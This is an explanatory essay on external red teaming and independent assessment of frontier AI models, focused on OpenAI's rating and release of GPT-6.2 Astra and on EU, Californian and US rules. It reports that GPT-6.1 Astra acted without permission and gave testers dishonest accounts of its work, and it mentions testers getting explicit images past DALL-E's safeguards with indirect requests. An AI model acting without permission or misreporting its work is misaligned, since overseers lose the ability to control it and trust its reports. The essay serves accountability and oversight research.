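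No single group has everything a good test needs. Company staff know the model best and can retest it after every change, but they work for the people who want to sell it. Crowds are more independent, but no developer would give thousands of strangers a version without safeguards, so crowds can test how well the safeguards hold but not how dangerous the model is without them. Government institutes can draw on knowledge that companies lack, but the NNSA's secrecy meant that the public learned almost nothing from a year of testing for nuclear weapons risks.

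### OpenAI's reasons for using outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for OpenAI's external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The second is to attack safeguards. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a kind of indirect request that got sexually explicit pictures past its defences, which OpenAI strengthened before release. The third is to bring in specialist knowledge, as when scientists judged how well the o1 models could write plans for biological experiments. The fourth is independent assessment, which is meant to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

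The fourth purpose is harder to achieve than the others when OpenAI picks the testers. Being paid by OpenAI doesn't change a virologist's expertise, but one who wants to be invited back may hesitate to write a damning report.

OpenAI chooses testers to suit the questions it wants answered. Its staff usually set the first priorities, using early test results, known problems with its content rules and the ways they expect people to use the model. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3 they looked more for experience of misinformation and bias in images. They may also consider testers' profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. Outside testers can then suggest other areas, but if the staff overlook a whole field at the start, they probably won't recruit the people who would have noticed it was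 missing.

Ahmad and colleagues describe several drawbacks of external red teaming. It takes a lot of money and staff time, and reading harmful material for days can hurt testers. Testers also see a model before their competitors do, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. As models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous, so fewer people are suitable, and many of them will already have ties to an AI company.

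### What makes an assessment independent

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses independent methods. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to a robustness assessment, because SecureBio chose its own tests.

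A confirmatory assessment, which checks the developer's own testing, can reveal that the developer gave up on a hard task after three attempts. But if the developer never tested an important capability, there may be nothing to check. An independent test can cover that capability, though an outsider with a week's access may not get the model to perform at its best. The Forum says developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This discretion is sensible if developers use it well, but it also lets them bring in outsiders too late to change much.

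The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, drew up the AEF-1 standard to limit that discretion. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party assessments. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra did fairly well on all three. SecureBio had access to a version without safeguards, chose its own methods, and reported the dates on which OpenAI supplied and replaced the models. Readers can use such a standard to judge whether an evaluator had a fair chance to find a problem, but not whether the tests were any good, because an evaluator with full access and freedom can still use a poor scaffold.

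*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). An 18-day test of one model, such as SecureBio's, would rank near the bottom of this scale. According to the paper, even the best current assessments lack features standard in more established industries.

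Giving more organisations access to a safeguard-free model creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse it. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, therefore treats access and security as one problem. For a capability test, the evaluator often needs only to send requests to the model, so the developer can keep the parameters on its own computers.

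The right to publish may matter more than any of this. If five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a real fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

A developer that commissioned five private reports and released only the most reassuring one could usually show the public a clean result, even if every evaluator was honest and fairly competent. There is no evidence that a frontier developer has done this, but readers can't rule it out unless evaluators agree in advance to publish their reports or the developer lists every assessment it commissioned.

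### From a tester's notes to a decision

OpenAI asks its outside testers to record what they typed, how the model answered, the type of harm, how serious it seems and why they think so. Staff then check each example against the company's rules. If no rule covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers and staff sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, and staff make the final decision.

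The better examples from red teaming become automated tests. After red teaming DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 use the testers' prompts as seeds to write many similar ones, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. One tester's discovery can therefore protect later models, but only against similar attacks.

For the most severe risks, OpenAI compares test results with its capability thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

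OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2's release, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and that this slows its releases. The post says the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in these decisions, but not how often.

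### How OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with ratings of Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. The evidence differs a great deal from one rating to another.

| Risk | Rating | Evidence | What OpenAI still had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | OpenAI's own tests, with outside tests by UK AISI and Irregular | Whether success in tests means success against many well-protected real systems |
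| Biology and chemistry | High | OpenAI's own tests, with outside results as additional information | Whether mixed results were still short of Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Five research tasks | Whether the tasks add up to the help of a capable engineer |

The cybersecurity rating has the best outside support. A model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, and GPT-6 Astra had already done so in September. That earlier model had solved 86 (38%) of the 226 challenges Irregular gave it on real systems, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while UK AISI placed the new model at the frontier. OpenAI did not have the strong evidence of a decline that it would have needed to rate the new model lower.

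Rating GPT-6 Astra Critical still took some judgement, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems without saying how many. The model failed most of Irregular's challenges, and the network in UK AISI's hardest test had no human defenders, so a sceptic could reasonably argue that the evidence falls short of the definition. The Critical rating was the cautious choice, because waiting for proof would have meant waiting for a model to break into real companies, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July.

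In biology, OpenAI's own results had barely changed since GPT-6 Astra, and among the outside testers only Sequitur found large improvements. OpenAI kept the rating at High. That was probably right, though nobody had tested whether the model helps people in a laboratory. Mowshowitz doubts the model deserves a Critical rating but says he isn't confident about that.

The layout of the system card also suggests that the outside testers had little formal weight in this decision. OpenAI lists the evaluations it used for the High and Critical levels in biology, and puts the work of Sequitur and SecureBio in a separate section headed "Additional informational assessments". Results in that section don't count towards a threshold, so they can't by themselves push a model over it. OpenAI did, however, act on SecureBio's discovery of a fault in the model's refusals.

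The self-improvement rating depends most on OpenAI's own judgement. None of the company's five tests measures what the threshold describes, a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable engineer would. OpenAI's staff had used the model in their own work, and that experience may be better evidence than the tests, but outsiders can't examine it. OpenAI rated the model High although a lower rating would have been easier to defend in public, and Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the result.

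### Three different responses

OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model rated High or Critical once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. Protections during GPT-6 Astra's development included stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, including stricter refusals. It planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to users approved for its Daybreak Red programme, whom it also monitors.

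Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had restricted GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* said OpenAI had reversed course by now selling models with comparable abilities to the public, and told banks to assume that attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That goes a little too far, since public users of GPT-6.2 Astra get refusals that approved GPT-6 Cyber customers mostly don't. But the criticism has some force, because limiting GPT-6 Cyber protects nobody from someone who can jailbreak GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in 2025 that every system UK AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

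OpenAI made a similar distinction after UK AISI published its results on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky cybersecurity requests. This is true and relevant to the risk from ordinary users, but it doesn't weaken UK AISI's finding about capability. The timing matters more for companies that have to defend their networks, because they could read the full results only two weeks after the model went on sale.

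GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result that stopped a release. OpenAI cancelled the model, which was due in October, after internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it followed instructions poorly, acted without permission and gave testers dishonest accounts of its work. Safeguards against misuse don't solve this problem, because the model might do something harmful even when a customer's request is harmless. OpenAI kept most of its investment, because it still planned to use the same base model for later GPT-6 releases, with new training to reward better behaviour.

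Ratings can also go out of date when the product built on the model changes. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, to the model's system card. An agent that works all day has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question, even if both run on the same model. Ahmad and colleagues warn more generally that a test at one moment may miss risks in a later version of the system.

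### What the rules require

The EU imposes the most direct legal duty to test. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which also calls for independent outside evaluators but makes exceptions, for instance when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Since June 2026 a 60-member Scientific Panel has helped assess these risks, according to LatticeFlow AI's *The US and EU Agree Frontier AI Models Pose Risks*. LatticeFlow sells AI evaluations, so it has an interest in describing them as necessary.

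California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. This makes the requirement weak, though it does let the public see when a model had no outside testing.

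In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). This framework applies to models according to legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework depends on what a model can do and may define catastrophic risk differently. A very large model could therefore fall under the law without reaching any of OpenAI's own thresholds, and a small but well-trained model could reach one of them without being covered by the law.

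The US government relies more on cooperation. In June 2026 the president signed an order introducing security reviews of advanced models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. His remark doesn't show whether the officials were satisfied or had too little time or authority to ask for more.

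On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor of internal controls could do the job properly without testing a model, by checking only that the company followed its own procedures. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several leading developers had already promised to support external red teaming, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

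### Is red teaming a show of accountability?

Critics argue that red teaming can make a company look accountable while leaving it in control. The developer chooses the testers, what they may examine and what to do about the results. Ahmad and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues titled "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?"

The GPT-6.2 release lends some support to the critics. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests behind the ratings, treated the outside biology results as additional information and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It was also advertising the model as the best in the world for scientists, so a long delay over biology would have been expensive. This doesn't mean the decision was wrong, but no one outside the company had the job of stopping the release if it was.

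Testing has changed what OpenAI releases, so the strong version of the criticism, that testing changes nothing, is false. Outside testers got OpenAI to strengthen DALL-E's defences before release and to add protections against voice imitation to GPT-4o. SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to replace a version of GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week. Because of internal tests, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship product that was weeks from launch, and let the head of its safety training explain why. A company that tested only for show would be very unlikely to do that.

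However, these cases don't show how often developers act on testers' findings. We know about most of them because the developer chose to describe them, and there is no list of the findings that developers ignored. If testers reported 50 serious problems and the company fixed ten, a system card that described only those ten would not reveal that the other 40 went unfixed.

The most expensive decision also came from an internal test, which found a fault that would have annoyed paying customers. The outside testers' findings led to repairs that took days or weeks and didn't stop a launch. The harder case would be a model that sells well and behaves well for customers but gives real help to someone making a weapon. An outside evaluator might consider its safeguards inadequate while the company disagrees. No developer has publicly cancelled a release on those grounds.

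In Tech Policy Press, critics propose setting up trusted outside institutions before a disaster forces governments to create them. Their model is the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by checking steam boilers. Independent funding would make it easier for an evaluator to deliver bad news, but the evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless a law granted access. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, concluded that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Two years later, OpenAI still sets its own thresholds, and its leaders can still reject its safety group's advice.
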